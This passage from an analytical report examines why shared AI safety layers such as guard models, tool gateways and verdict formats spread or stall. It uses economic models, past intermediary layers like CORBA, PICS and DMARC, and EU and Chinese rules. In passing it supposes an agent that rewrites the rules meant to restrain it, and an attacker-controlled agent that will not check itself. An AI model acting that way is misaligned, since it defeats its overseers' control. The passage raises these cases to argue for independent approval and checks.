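These numbers are invented too, but the differences between the rows are realistic. A company gains little from a private tool interface, while a common one gives it access to everybody's tools. Its own safety rules, however, fit its work, and other companies' rules may be of little use to it. This would help explain why MCP spread quickly while harm categories still differ so much. It also suggests that better cooperation alone won't produce common rules, because they wouldn't be worthwhile for this company even if everyone else adopted them.

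### Why a large supplier may refuse

Customers might gain from compatible layers that suppliers don't want to offer. Suppose one supplier dominates the market and a small rival asks to make their products work together. Katz and Shapiro's equations give the result for a simple case in which production and compatibility cost nothing, no customer would pay more than 10 for the product without its network, and the value of any large network levels off at about 20.

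| | One dominant supplier, incompatible | Two compatible suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 15 | 10 |
| Units sold | 15 | 20 |
| Large supplier's profit | 225 | 100 |
| Small supplier's profit | 0 | 100 |
| Customers' gain | 112.5 | 200 |
| Total | 337.5 | 400 |

Compatibility raises the total by 62.5, but the large supplier loses 125 and the small one gains only 100. Even if the small supplier handed over its entire gain, the large one would refuse. Katz and Shapiro find more generally that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. Their model covers a single period, and they warn that it is too early to draw policy conclusions from it.

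Anthropic and Google gave away MCP and Agent2Agent, but a developer's support for open tool interfaces is weak evidence that it will support portable safety policies. Farrell and Simcoe call a platform vertically open if outsiders can supply things that work with it, and horizontally open if rival platforms can use those things too. Every tool that someone builds for MCP makes Claude more useful, so Anthropic gains from vertical openness even though rivals can use the same tools. But a format that let customers move their safety policies from Claude to Gemini would mainly make it easier for them to leave.

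### Converters

Every company that has to adopt a common standard must agree to it, but a single company can build a converter without asking anyone. Berg (1988) treats such "gateway technologies" as an alternative to standardisation. David and Bunn used the same term in a 1988 article on the history of electricity supply, where converters let direct-current and alternating-current systems work together.

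Farrell and Simcoe list several advantages of converters: each side can keep the system it prefers, the two sides don't have to agree on a winner, and whoever benefits from the converter usually pays for it. any-guardrail is a converter for guard models.

Return to the company that needed n above one half. Suppose a converter gives companies outside the shared layer 60% of its network benefit, so that staying out is worth 4 + 6n. The condition for joining becomes 2 + 10n > 3 + 4 + 6n, or

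2 + 4n > 7.

This requires n to be above 1.25, which is impossible. Even if every other company used the shared layer, this one would stay out.

More generally, if the converter supplies a share q of the network benefit, the company joins when n > 0.5/(1 − q). A poor converter that supplies 20% of the benefit raises the threshold from 50% to 62.5%. One that supplies half raises it to 100%, and with any better converter the company never joins.

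Whether the converter does harm depends on what would have happened without it. If 30% of companies use the shared layer, adoption has stalled, and the converter helps the companies outside by raising the value each gets from 4 to 5.8. If 60% use it, the rest would have joined without the converter. With the converter, each of them gets 7.6 by staying out and only 5 by joining alone, so they all stay out, although they would have got 9 each by joining together. The companies already using the layer also lose, getting 8 each instead of 12.

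*Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) similarly found that markets without converters are often inefficient, but that adding converters can make matters worse. It also found that a technology's only supplier may have an incentive to make conversion costly. In the illustration, if the owner of the shared layer degraded the converter so that it delivered 10% of the benefit instead of 60%, the threshold would fall to about 56%. With 60% of companies already inside, the rest would then join. Buyers who rely on a converter should therefore check who controls the interfaces it depends on.

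Converters can also help companies move to a shared layer. *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters* describes them as the traditional way to ease migration from one network technology to another. A hospital could move one department at a time while a converter keeps the old rules working. This makes switching easier, and the converter contributes to convergence if the hospital later turns it off. But if the converter works well enough, the hospital may never finish the move.

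### Can AI agents translate between any two layers?

Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that AI agents make converters so easy to build that closed interfaces lose much of their power. An agent can read two interface descriptions, match their fields and write the code to connect them. If a service has no interface for programs, the agent can use its website as a person would. Marro and Torr cite WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, where the best score rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%.

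If they are right, a company could ask an agent to read its settings in Amazon's guardrails and write matching ones for Google's. Changing supplier might take days instead of months, and suppliers would find it harder to keep customers who wanted to leave.

Agents would weaken lock-in by lowering the switching cost, but they wouldn't necessarily produce a common layer, because in the model they also improve the converter. If the switching cost falls to zero and the converter still supplies 60% of the network benefit, the company joins once n passes one half, as it did originally. If agents also raise the converter's share to 90%, the company never joins. Companies could then change suppliers easily even though each supplier kept its own categories and rules, which would be good enough for many buyers.

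Safety rules are also riskier to translate than messages. Suppose a policy has 40 rules and an agent translates each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It will translate the whole policy correctly only 67% of the time. Errors in rules can also be harder to notice, because a mistranslated rule may never match anything, while a mistranslated message often makes the application fail. Marro and Torr acknowledge that agents can invent correspondences or leave out critical fields, and that the resulting damage can go unnoticed.

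Some rules, such as the school's alert about a pupil's intent to self-harm, may have no equivalent in another layer. An agent could write a replacement, but a person would still have to test it.

Marro and Torr want website owners and agent developers to agree on permissions, monitoring and open protocols, partly because a company that is no longer locked in to its filter's supplier could become locked in to the agent that connects everything. This is especially dangerous if that agent can also rewrite the rules meant to restrain it, so someone other than the agent should approve those changes.

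### Who gains from a safer layer?

The model includes only the company's own gains. But a filter that stops an AI system from helping with a biological weapon mostly benefits people who have no contract with the company. Suppose the shared layer's benefit to these outsiders exceeds the private variant's by 4. If that benefit is included, adoption is worthwhile once n passes 10%, but the company still waits until n passes 50%.

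*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) concludes from the history of internet protocols that protocols succeed most easily when those who have to do the work also get most of the benefit. By that standard, layers that control spending and prevent data leaks should spread fastest, because overspending and leaks hurt the company itself. PayPal's gateway fits this pattern, since it controls spending and personal data but doesn't check answers by default, though it is only one example.

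Buyers also have trouble telling which layer is better. They notice false alarms because users complain, but they may never learn of a harmful answer that gets through. Sellers therefore have more reason to compete on speed, price and few false alarms than on catching harm. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose buyers would pay 6 for a careful filter and 3 for a careless one, but can't tell them apart. If half the filters are careful, buyers will offer 4.5. If a careful filter costs 5 to provide, its sellers will leave the market, and only careless filters will remain.

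A common test would help buyers more than a common interface would, though a common interface would make testing cheaper. Sellers of weak filters have little reason to support either. Farrell and Simcoe point out that buyers become more sceptical of self-interested statements when performance is hard to measure, so these sellers' claims won't be enough to convince them.

Developers have reasons to keep part of a layer private. Suppose a new kind of misuse appears once in every ten million requests. A developer that handles a billion requests a month sees about 100 examples and can train a classifier on them, while a small gateway that handles 20 million sees two. If they pooled their data, the gateway would gain far more, and the developer would give up an advantage over its rivals. The examples may also contain users' private messages or instructions that are dangerous to circulate. A developer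 may also want to keep the filter secret so that attackers can't test attacks on a copy.

Some of these reasons are good, and buyers can't easily tell them from the commercial ones. But none of them prevents a developer from using a common format for verdicts.

Liability could push companies toward a shared layer or away from it. If courts treated using a common layer as evidence of reasonable care, joining would bring a legal benefit. If that benefit were worth 3 in the model, the threshold would fall from 50% to 20%. But a shared layer may also create detailed logs that a plaintiff could use to show that the company knew about a danger. If that risk alone counted as 3 against joining, the threshold would rise from 50% to 80%. A company might also join mainly so it can blame the supplier when something goes wrong, and then it would have little reason to check how well the layer works. Liability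 would therefore probably make companies take more care, but it wouldn't by itself lead them to adopt the same layer.

### What makes a protocol succeed?

Thaler and Aboba wrote their document, RFC 5218, for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that helps guide the internet's technical development. They count a protocol as successful if it meets its original goals and many people use it. Their conditions for initial success, and for the much wider spread they call "wild success", relate to universality, openness and manageability as follows.

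| Condition | What it affects | How safety layers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits exceed costs for whoever must change something | Coverage, manageability | Good for leaks and spending, weaker for harm to outsiders |
| An organisation can start alone | Coverage | Good for gateways, poor for shared verdict formats |
| Open specification and code | Openness, commonality | Several gateways and formats qualify, but many filters don't |
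| No legal or financial limits on use | Openness | Good for freely licensed code, poor for hosted filters |
| Everyone affected can take part in maintenance | Openness | Better at foundations than at single companies |
| Sound technical design | Manageability | Varies |
| Room for extensions | Commonality, manageability | Essential, since harms and policies change |
| No limit on scale near the intended size | Coverage | Automatic checks can grow, but human review can't easily |
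| Adequate protection against threats | Reliability | Unproven for many products |

The costs in the first row include new hardware, staff training, interference with existing tools and changes to how a business makes money. How easy a layer is to manage therefore affects whether it spreads, as well as how well it works afterwards. A small laboratory may reject a free gateway because it has no staff to maintain one.

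Thaler and Aboba found that a protocol's success depended most on meeting a real need and letting adopters start without waiting for others. When rival protocols were similar on both, open specifications and code became important, and sometimes an inferior design won because it was open. Open maintenance could come later, so one company's initial control need not prevent formats such as Microsoft's Agent Control Specification from succeeding.

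A bigger obstacle is that a common verdict format is useful only when both the platform that runs the agent and the engine that checks the agent support it. A company can benefit from a gateway soon after installing it, but a platform that adds support for the format first gains nothing until a compatible engine exists. A developer could get around this by supplying adapters for products already in use, or by releasing a platform and an engine together.

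Thaler and Aboba chose their eight case studies as illustrations and don't offer a statistical test. It is also easier to explain why a protocol succeeded than to predict which one will. They suggest waiting about five to ten years before judging that a protocol has failed. AARTS appeared only in March 2026, so its lack of outside adopters so far is weak evidence against it.

Good design and security had little effect on a protocol's initial success, which is the finding that matters most for safety. Attackers often took an interest only after a protocol became popular. WEP, an early security system for wireless networks, spread widely despite serious flaws because it met a need and each network could adopt it independently. The wider Wi-Fi standard was extensible enough that engineers could replace WEP without replacing Wi-Fi. A shared safety layer could also spread with a poor filter inside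 it, so it should let operators replace the filter separately.

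## What happened to earlier intermediary layers?

Some intermediary layers became part of everyday computing, while others faded despite strong backing. Five earlier cases are useful for judging AI safety layers: CORBA, a standard for connecting programs; PICS, a scheme for labelling websites; checks that mail servers run on senders; firewalls and proxies inside networks; and third-party filters for social media.

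### CORBA, a standard written by committee

In the early 1990s, a programmer who wanted programs on different kinds of computer to work together often had to write all the connecting code by hand. The Object Management Group (OMG), a large software consortium, designed CORBA to replace that work with one open standard. A company described its program's functions in a neutral language, and CORBA software carried requests between programs, such as a C++ program on one machine and a Java program on another.

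*The Rise and Fall of CORBA* (Henning, 2006) describes CORBA's rapid rise and decline. After version 2.0 came out in 1997, companies built critical systems on CORBA and many vendors sold competing products. By 2006, companies mostly used it inside their own networks, though its use was still growing in real-time and embedded systems.

Outside events contributed to CORBA's decline. Microsoft backed a rival, DCOM, and later SOAP, a way of sending requests between programs over the web. Companies were building their online businesses on web technology, which CORBA didn't work with. The collapse of internet companies in the early 2000s drove several vendors out of the market.

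Henning mostly blames how the OMG wrote its standards. Members voted on technology many of them barely understood. When companies submitted rival drafts, members often asked them to merge all the features into one specification. One interface needed more than 200 lines of definitions for a job that Henning says takes about 30. The OMG didn't require a working implementation before approving a standard, so it published some that nobody could fully implement. Vendors also mixed their own features with the standard ones, and customers who had chosen an open standard found it surprisingly costly to change supplier.

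CORBA also lacked a good way to upgrade gradually. Changing an interface generally broke the connection between old and new programs, so a company had to replace them all at once. And each service needed its own opening in the company's firewall, which security teams disliked.

Henning had sat on the OMG's architecture board, and by 2006 he was chief scientist of a company with a competing product. *Rise Fall of CORBA Very Good Article* (2006), a review, mentions this bias but calls his history accurate, except that CORBA had critics all along and its rise was less triumphant than he describes. In *CORBA Post Mortem*, O'Callahan (2006) is less pessimistic about committees. He thinks software markets need specifications shared by several vendors, because network effects otherwise favour a monopoly, and he cites the internet as proof that the process can work.

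Henning recommends standardising only what already works, and approving no standard without a reference implementation and a few realistic projects built on it. MCP and OpenAI's request format do well on this test, since companies were using both before any committee could add to them. Verdict formats are at more risk. If a committee merged AARTS with Microsoft's Agent Control Specification by keeping every feature, platforms would have to support five verdicts, two of which ("ask" and "escalate") mean nearly the same thing.

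CORBA carried requests without judging them. It is a good precedent for gateways and message formats, and says little about guard models.

### PICS, a filter without labels

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) announced the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) in September 1995. In *Industry and Academia Join Forces to Develop Platform for Internet Content Selection* (1995), it promised people a free way to control what they received online. The Independent's *What's in it?* reported that the group had 39 members, including Microsoft, IBM, AOL and Netscape. According to MIT News, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, predicted that most access controls would be built on PICS within twelve months.

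PICS was a format for labeling websites. A gambling site, for example, would add a few lines of code to declare that it offered gambling. A parent would set the browser to block gambling, and the browser would read the label before it showed the page. PICS let others define the categories, and both site owners and third parties could label sites.

Microsoft built a PICS filter into Internet Explorer 3 and kept it in later versions, but hardly anyone labelled their sites. The Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), which promoted the labels, used to mention about 100,000 sites in its database. Archer, who worked there for more than eight years, doubts in *ICRAfail* (2009) that even 10,000 ever carried a label.

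A browser could only allow or block an unlabelled page. If 5% of the pages a child visited had labels, a parent could block the other 95% or let them all through unchecked. This is the choice between failing closed and failing open, except that the check was missing nearly all the time.

Site owners had little reason to label their sites. Archer sums up the problem as a question that ICRA never managed to answer, "why bother?" Most of the companies on ICRA's own board never labelled their sites. *Ratings for news sites?* (Lasica, 1997) reported that news organisations had also rejected ratings for their sites.

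ICRA also expected churches, child-welfare groups and similar organisations to publish ready-made filter settings so parents wouldn't have to work through a vocabulary of 46 terms, but almost none did. Film classification bodies refused because one wrongly allowed site would have embarrassed them. ICRA then wrote its own filter, funded by member companies about £30,000 at a time, but it was so bad that some users had to reformat their hard drives.

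Nobody maintained the browser's filter either. When Microsoft was preparing Internet Explorer 7, it had to ask ICRA how the feature worked, because everyone who had built it had left. By then ICRA had moved to a newer label format that the browser couldn't read, so from about the end of 2006 ICRA asked site owners to add labels in both formats. W3C replaced PICS with another standard in 2009, a year after ICRA had in effect closed.

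A much cruder label from the American adult industry did better. It was a single tag meaning "restricted to adults", identical on every page, and several filtering products recognised it. The industry wanted the tag for its own political reasons, and filters could treat it as one clue among many.

Today's AI filters don't depend on labels from the people they check, much like the automatic classifiers that beat PICS. Those classifiers were already decent twenty years ago, according to Archer's *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail*. The failure of PICS is therefore poor evidence that guard models will fail, though it is a better warning about systems that rely on self-declaration. In MCP, for instance, a supplier can declare that a tool only reads data, but that declaration may be careless or dishonest, and under the specification, applications should not rely on such declarations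 from servers they don't trust.

Chatbot filters could also end up without templates, as ICRA did, because a children's charity that published settings for one would risk its reputation whenever a bad answer got through.

### Email authentication, common but often switched off

Email originally let any server send a message under anyone's address. Three open standards tackle this. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check. DMARC ties these checks to the sender address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner publish an instruction to quarantine messages that fail, reject them or do nothing.

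Voluntary adoption of SPF was slow. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) collects surveys from 2014 to 2018 of the million most popular websites. They found SPF on about 37% of domains, then 47% of those that receive mail, and later 54%.

Change came faster when powerful organisations ordered it. In 2017 the US government told its civilian agencies to adopt all three standards within a year and to set DMARC to reject. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among the agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months.

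Large mail providers had no authority over senders but controlled the inboxes. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that from February 2024, anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate their mail. Yahoo introduced similar rules, and Microsoft followed in May 2025, according to dmarcian's *Yahoo and Google DMARC Required*. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that Gmail slows down bulk mail from domains with no DMARC record.

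Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's own figures for the effect: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, and 265 billion fewer in 2024. If both figures describe the same traffic, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

DMARC records also became more common. EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services, found valid records on 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023 and 52.1% in early 2026 (*2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report*, 2026). But only 22.9% of the domains had a policy to quarantine or reject mail that failed DMARC checks. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found a similar result in a list of a million domains. In July 2026, 458,467 of them had a DMARC record, and 46.9% of those enforced it, or about 22% of the whole list.

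Berezin blames the providers' rules, which required a record but accepted one set to "do nothing". About 91,000 domains had published the same bare starter record, which has no address for reports and protects nobody. The rules still had some use, because they also made bulk senders pass the underlying checks. Google's figures count messages, while Berezin's count domains.

An operator could treat an AI safety layer the same way. If a customer's contract requires a guard model, the operator could install one in shadow mode and never switch on blocking. It would still count as covered in any survey.

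*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's main technical standards, moved DMARC onto its Standards Track only in May 2026. By then, Google and Yahoo had been requiring it for more than two years.

The providers could impose their rules because so much mail goes to so few companies. Berezin found that Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of the domains that accept any. The share of domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%. One reader who runs servers for his family said that Gmail usually marks his mail as spam and that he feared a stricter DMARC policy would make things worse. Berezin replied that a stricter policy was safer than it felt, but that Microsoft's process for unblocking a sender sometimes ends without a reply. Mailing lists also cause problems,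 because forwarding a legitimate message can make it fail the checks.

Email providers use DMARC, a common open standard, to check that a message came from the domain it claims, such as example.com. A message that passes can still be spam, because spammers can register and authenticate their own domains. Each provider therefore also judges content with its own private filter. Google says Gmail's filter blocks nearly 15 billion messages a day. Email is probably the closest precedent for AI safety layers, where tool calls and credentials could come to use common open standards while guard models remain proprietary.

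The comparison is weaker for enforcement. Google can look up a sender's DMARC record in a public directory and test the signature on each message, but it has no comparable way to look up another company's miss rate.

### Middleboxes, which spread without a standard

A middlebox is a device on the path between two computers that does more than pass traffic along, such as a firewall or a proxy. Companies and network operators each bought their own, with no common plan, and benefited without waiting for anyone else.

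The classic case for caution, *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), predates most of these devices. It argues that the network often can't guarantee what an application needs, because only the programs at each end have the information needed to tell whether a result is correct. In one network it describes, gateways checked data for errors on every link, so programmers assumed that transfers were safe. But one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its own memory, where the link checks didn't apply. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts.

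The paper allows for intermediate checks as long as nobody mistakes them for the final one. For example, a tool gateway can refuse payments above a limit, but the bank should still check each payment in case the gateway altered it or the agent bypassed the gateway.

The end-to-end argument works less well when one of the ends can't be trusted. Blumenthal and Clark made this point in 2001, when many people on the internet no longer trusted those they were communicating with. An agent under an attacker's control will not check itself, and a user who wants help with a weapon will not install a filter against it, so someone else has to run those checks.

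Middleboxes also made the internet harder to change. In an early example described by Henning, CORBA needed a firewall opening for each service, while SOAP sent everything through port 80, which companies already left open for the web. Customers saw this as a great advantage, but Henning thought that view was naive. A firewall that filtered traffic by port could no longer distinguish a web page from a command to another program.

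TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, ran into worse trouble. Engineers designed version 1.3 so that older equipment could ignore what it didn't recognise, but some middleboxes dropped the connection instead. When Google switched on a draft version in Chrome in early 2017, proxies from one vendor, Blue Coat, dropped users' connections, and Google had to switch it off. The final standard, published in August 2018, includes a compatibility mode that disguises a new connection as a resumed session of version 1.2. The old version field is still set to 1.2, the real version number is in an extension, and the two sides can exchange an extra message that does nothing.

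The companies that owned the faulty boxes often did not know they were delaying everyone else. Google's engineers later made Chrome put random, meaningless values into fields reserved for future options. Equipment that can't handle an unknown value then fails immediately, while its maker can still fix it.

AI gateways could cause similar trouble. Suppose a gateway rejects any tool call with a field it doesn't recognize, and a new version of MCP adds an optional one. Calls that use the field would fail until every operator updated, so tool makers would avoid it. An AI gateway is easier to repair than many old middleboxes, because applications connect to it deliberately and its operator usually knows it is there. But rejecting unknown fields is sometimes the safe choice, since an unfamiliar field might change what an action does. TLS engineers could tell middleboxes to ignore what they didn't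 recognize, but doing the same would be dangerous for a gateway that handles payments.

### Third-party filters for social media

In 2020, Fukuyama and colleagues proposed letting users choose their own filters. They were less worried about harmful posts than about a few companies deciding what millions of people see. Stanford HAI names one existing example from 2021, NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news sources. Fukuyama acknowledged there might be too little demand, and suggested the government might have to make platforms share advertising revenue with the filter companies.

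Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, supports letting users choose their own content filters but doubts that this works yet. In her view, such filters avoid two legal problems in the United States, where the First Amendment stops lawmakers from ordering platforms to remove most false or offensive speech, or to carry particular messages.

Keller's practical objections are harder to answer. Facebook employed tens of thousands of moderators working in dozens of languages, and a small filter company couldn't match that. Companies could share basic research, such as the translation of a song or the meaning of a slang term. But facts and judgments are hard to separate, so a shared database might spread the large platforms' opinions to every filter and recreate the uniformity that the filters were supposed to end. Keller cites ICRA as a warning, because its outside curators never turned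 up and would have had no way to earn money.

Privacy may be the hardest problem to solve. A user can let a filter company read her own posts, but she can't consent for friends whose private posts appear in her feed. If the filter can't read those posts, it misses much of the feed. In a study of Facebook that Keller cites, the average user had 328 friends, only about 54 of whom had public profiles.

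Reisman (2023), in *How Third-Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy*, proposes that a few large, accredited companies hold the private data. Many small filter companies would send their algorithms to these data holders and get back rankings without seeing any posts. This could protect the privacy of the people who wrote the posts, but it adds another intermediary that everyone has to trust, and nobody has shown that it works at scale.

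*Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta et al., 2024) concludes that outside filters on the big platforms need those platforms' permission, and that moderation on any platform needs a business model that pays for it. Platforms have withdrawn permission before. Block Together let Twitter users share lists of blocked accounts until Twitter stopped them from exporting the lists. Block Party, which filtered out harassment, halted its Twitter service after Twitter started charging for access.

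More open networks have made more progress. Bluesky lets users choose among feeds and "labelers", outside teams that apply tags such as hate speech or gore to posts. Each user decides whether to hide posts with a given tag, show them behind a warning or ignore the tag. On Mastodon, whoever runs a server sets its rules. Gobo, a non-profit project, combines posts from several platforms and lets users choose how to sort them. Results on Bluesky have been mixed. Some labeling teams couldn't keep up with requests, and others disbanded after disagreements. Several contributors to the 2024 paper wrote in Just Security that it was unclear how many users knew the labelers existed. They want standards bodies to agree on common access rules, and lawmakers to clarify when a filter company is liable.

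Singh, writing for ProMarket, thinks even a thriving market for filters would tend to concentrate in a few large companies, because they have more data and users get tired of choosing. She would require platforms to give every filter company the same access and bar platforms from offering their own recommendation algorithms. She also wants stronger data protection, and bargaining rights for publishers and advertisers, in case the market concentrates anyway.

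Some of these objections matter less for AI. A chatbot conversation usually has one human participant, so it contains less of other people's private material, though users do paste in emails and contracts. Companies already pay for gateways because they save money and prevent leaks. An LLM judge can apply a written policy without thousands of moderators, which weakens Keller's point about cost, though people still have to write the policy and test it in each language.

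Access remains a problem for people who use a developer's own chatbot app, because they can add only the safety layers that the app or browser allows. Singh's ban on platforms' own algorithms would also work badly for AI systems, because it would stop developers from filtering their own models, and only whoever runs a model can use probes on it.

Letting users choose their own filters can't replace every other safety layer. Hogg and colleagues point out that hiding an abusive post from its target does little if everyone else can still read it. A person who wanted dangerous instructions from an AI would pick a filter that allowed them.

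### What separates the layers that spread?

The ratings in this table are rough judgments. They describe CORBA and PICS at their peak and the other three as they are now.

| | Coverage | Commonality | Openness | Manageability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORBA | Moderate | High on paper, lower in practice | High | Poor, no gradual upgrades | Survived in niches |
| PICS | Very low | High for the format, low for its use | High | Poor, few could label or filter easily | Abandoned |
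| Email authentication | High, but enforcement is patchy | High | High | Good for large senders, harder for small ones | Common and partly effective |
| Middleboxes | Very high | Low | Mostly low | Fair for owners, poor for everyone else | Everywhere, and an obstacle to change |
| Social-media filters | Very low | Low | High on Bluesky, low on large platforms | Depends on the platform | Small experiments |

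Email authentication and middleboxes spread furthest, and in both cases someone controlled a point that traffic had to pass through. A mail provider could slow or refuse a message, and a company could put a firewall on its only internet connection. ICRA could only ask site owners for help, and social-media filters depend on platforms that compete with them for control of the feed.

The successful layers also benefited whoever installed them, even before others did the same. A firewall, for example, protects its owner from the first day. This early benefit is one of the conditions in Thaler and Aboba's list. Email authentication only partly met this condition, and senders adopted it slowly until receivers required it for delivery.

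Neither openness nor support from famous companies distinguishes the layers that spread from those that faded. CORBA and PICS were open and faded, while middleboxes are mostly closed and spread widely. PICS faded even though it had more such support than almost any other standard. Manageability seems to matter more after a layer is installed. Middleboxes were easy enough to install, but problems began when protocols changed and nobody updated the boxes.

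Five cases can't prove much of this. A condition whose presence was decided by a coin toss in each case would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes. Someone who tried twenty such unrelated conditions would have a 47% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The outcomes also aren't simple successes and failures, and the cases aren't independent, since firewalls helped SOAP against CORBA and Keller's argument about social media draws on ICRA.

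The choice of cases matters too. People write post-mortems about famous failures but seldom about layers that work without trouble. ODBC, for example, has let programs use different makers' databases through one interface since the 1990s. Microsoft led its development and put it into Windows, so adding it to the table would strengthen the case that a powerful sponsor helps. Adding DCOM, which Microsoft also sponsored but later dropped, would weaken that case.

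### How far does an AI filter resemble them?

Most of the successful checks have an exact answer. A DKIM signature either matches the message or doesn't, and two receivers with the same message and the same key should agree. There is no such test for whether something is harmful. Even ICRA, which asked only yes-or-no questions, had to decide whether a national lottery counted as gambling and how small a swimsuit could be before it counted as nudity. A Home Office page about drugs quoted members of the public who swore, so a label for swearing would have been accurate but would have misled parents about the page.

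The difference affects how a standards body could test products. A single wrong verdict on a valid signature shows that a DKIM program has a bug. A guard model with a 10% miss rate is expected to miss some harmful texts, so one miss doesn't show that it is faulty. A tester would need about 3,800 harmful examples for each guard to have a good chance of telling a 10% miss rate from a 12% one. The examples would also become less useful as developers trained on them and users found new ways to ask.

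The other large difference is that AI models change faster than internet protocols. TLS 1.2 was ten years old when version 1.3 replaced it, and middleboxes still weren't ready. AI developers release new models every few months, and each one may need new thresholds, new probes or new categories of harm. A standard that specified the filter itself would soon be out of date. Email avoided this problem because a DMARC record doesn't specify how to recognise spam, so Google can retrain its filter without asking senders to change anything.

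## Can law or large buyers make a common layer universal?

Google and Yahoo made email authentication hard to ignore by setting conditions for bulk senders. Governments can try something similar through laws, and large buyers through contracts, but so far neither has made AI companies use a common safety layer. The EU and the American states mostly tell companies which risks to manage and let them decide how. China prescribes checks on what users type, but each company still builds its own checks.

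### Four kinds of rule

Suppose lawmakers are worried about AI agents that make payments for a bank's customers. They could write any of these rules:

| Rule | Example | Coverage | Commonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The agent must not pay anyone the customer hasn't approved | Only if a layer is the easiest way to comply | None |
| Equipment | Every payment must pass a check and leave a log entry | High among the banks bound by the rule | None |
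| Standard | Any check must report its verdict in a named format | None by itself | High for whatever the standard fixes |
| Access | An outside tester must be able to try the check | None | None directly, but testers can compare layers |

A bank could obey the result rule by barring its agent from making payments. The equipment rule would put a layer in every bank, but twenty banks could install twenty incompatible ones. It also gives companies a reason to do only the minimum needed to comply, as some domain owners did when they published DMARC records set to "do nothing". Lawmakers would have to combine the equipment and standard rules to get compatible layers in every bank.

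*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) separates regulatory interoperability, where rules in different places overlap and agree, from technical interoperability, where systems connect. The first doesn't guarantee the second, so two countries could pass identical equipment rules and still have no layer in common.

### What does the EU's AI Act require?

The AI Act does not require an intermediary safety layer. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Three of these duties come close to describing a layer:

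- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system and stop it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against manipulated inputs.

A gateway could help with all three, but the maker of a recruitment product could instead build logging into the product, put a stop button on the recruiter's screen and test the model against manipulated CVs. Article 15 sets no maximum miss rate. Most office assistants and customer-service chatbots fall outside the high-risk group, so full compliance would still leave a lot of AI use without a layer.

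A common layer could come from harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching duty, which is a strong incentive. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their April 2025 deadline, and the European Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging, so logs may become common well before verdicts do.

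From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans AI-generated intimate imagery made without the depicted person's consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It sets the required result and lets companies decide how to achieve it. A company that runs an image generator will probably want a filter to comply, but it can choose any filter, or train the model to refuse.

The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply. Its safety chapter lists examples of safeguards, including filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. It also commits signatories to give independent evaluators free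 access to their most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Ansari points out that a threshold like this counts only the computing used in training. A developer can make a smaller model more capable by having it do more work on each answer, for instance by sampling many attempts and picking the best. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design takes 10²⁴ in another, far below the EU's threshold.

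### China's keyword lists and question banks

China's rules come closest to a compulsory filter. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. It is formally a recommendation, but providers must satisfy regulators before launching to the public, so they have good reason to follow it.

The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that listed 31 risks, including discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and content that violates "core socialist values". Providers had to use keywords, classifiers or similar methods to check what users typed. The keyword list needed at least 10,000 entries covering 17 of the risks, while the classifiers had to cover all 31. If a user entered prohibited material three times in a row, or five times in a day, the provider was supposed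 to take steps such as suspending the service.

TC260-003 also required models to meet test thresholds. Each provider had to write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and test a random sample of at least 300 from each set. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second. In effect, these thresholds limited the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and the EU's AI Act sets no such limits.

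A sample of 300 questions is rather small for this test. A service that really misses 4% of such questions would fail about 15% of the time by chance, and one that misses 6% would pass about 28% of the time. The larger weakness is that providers write their own questions, so two companies can both report 95% even if one has written a much easier set.

These rules should make safety layers widespread among public chatbots in China, though not among tools that a company builds only for its own staff. They also make the layers somewhat alike, because providers use the same list of risks and the same pass marks. Each company keeps its keywords, classifiers and test questions private.

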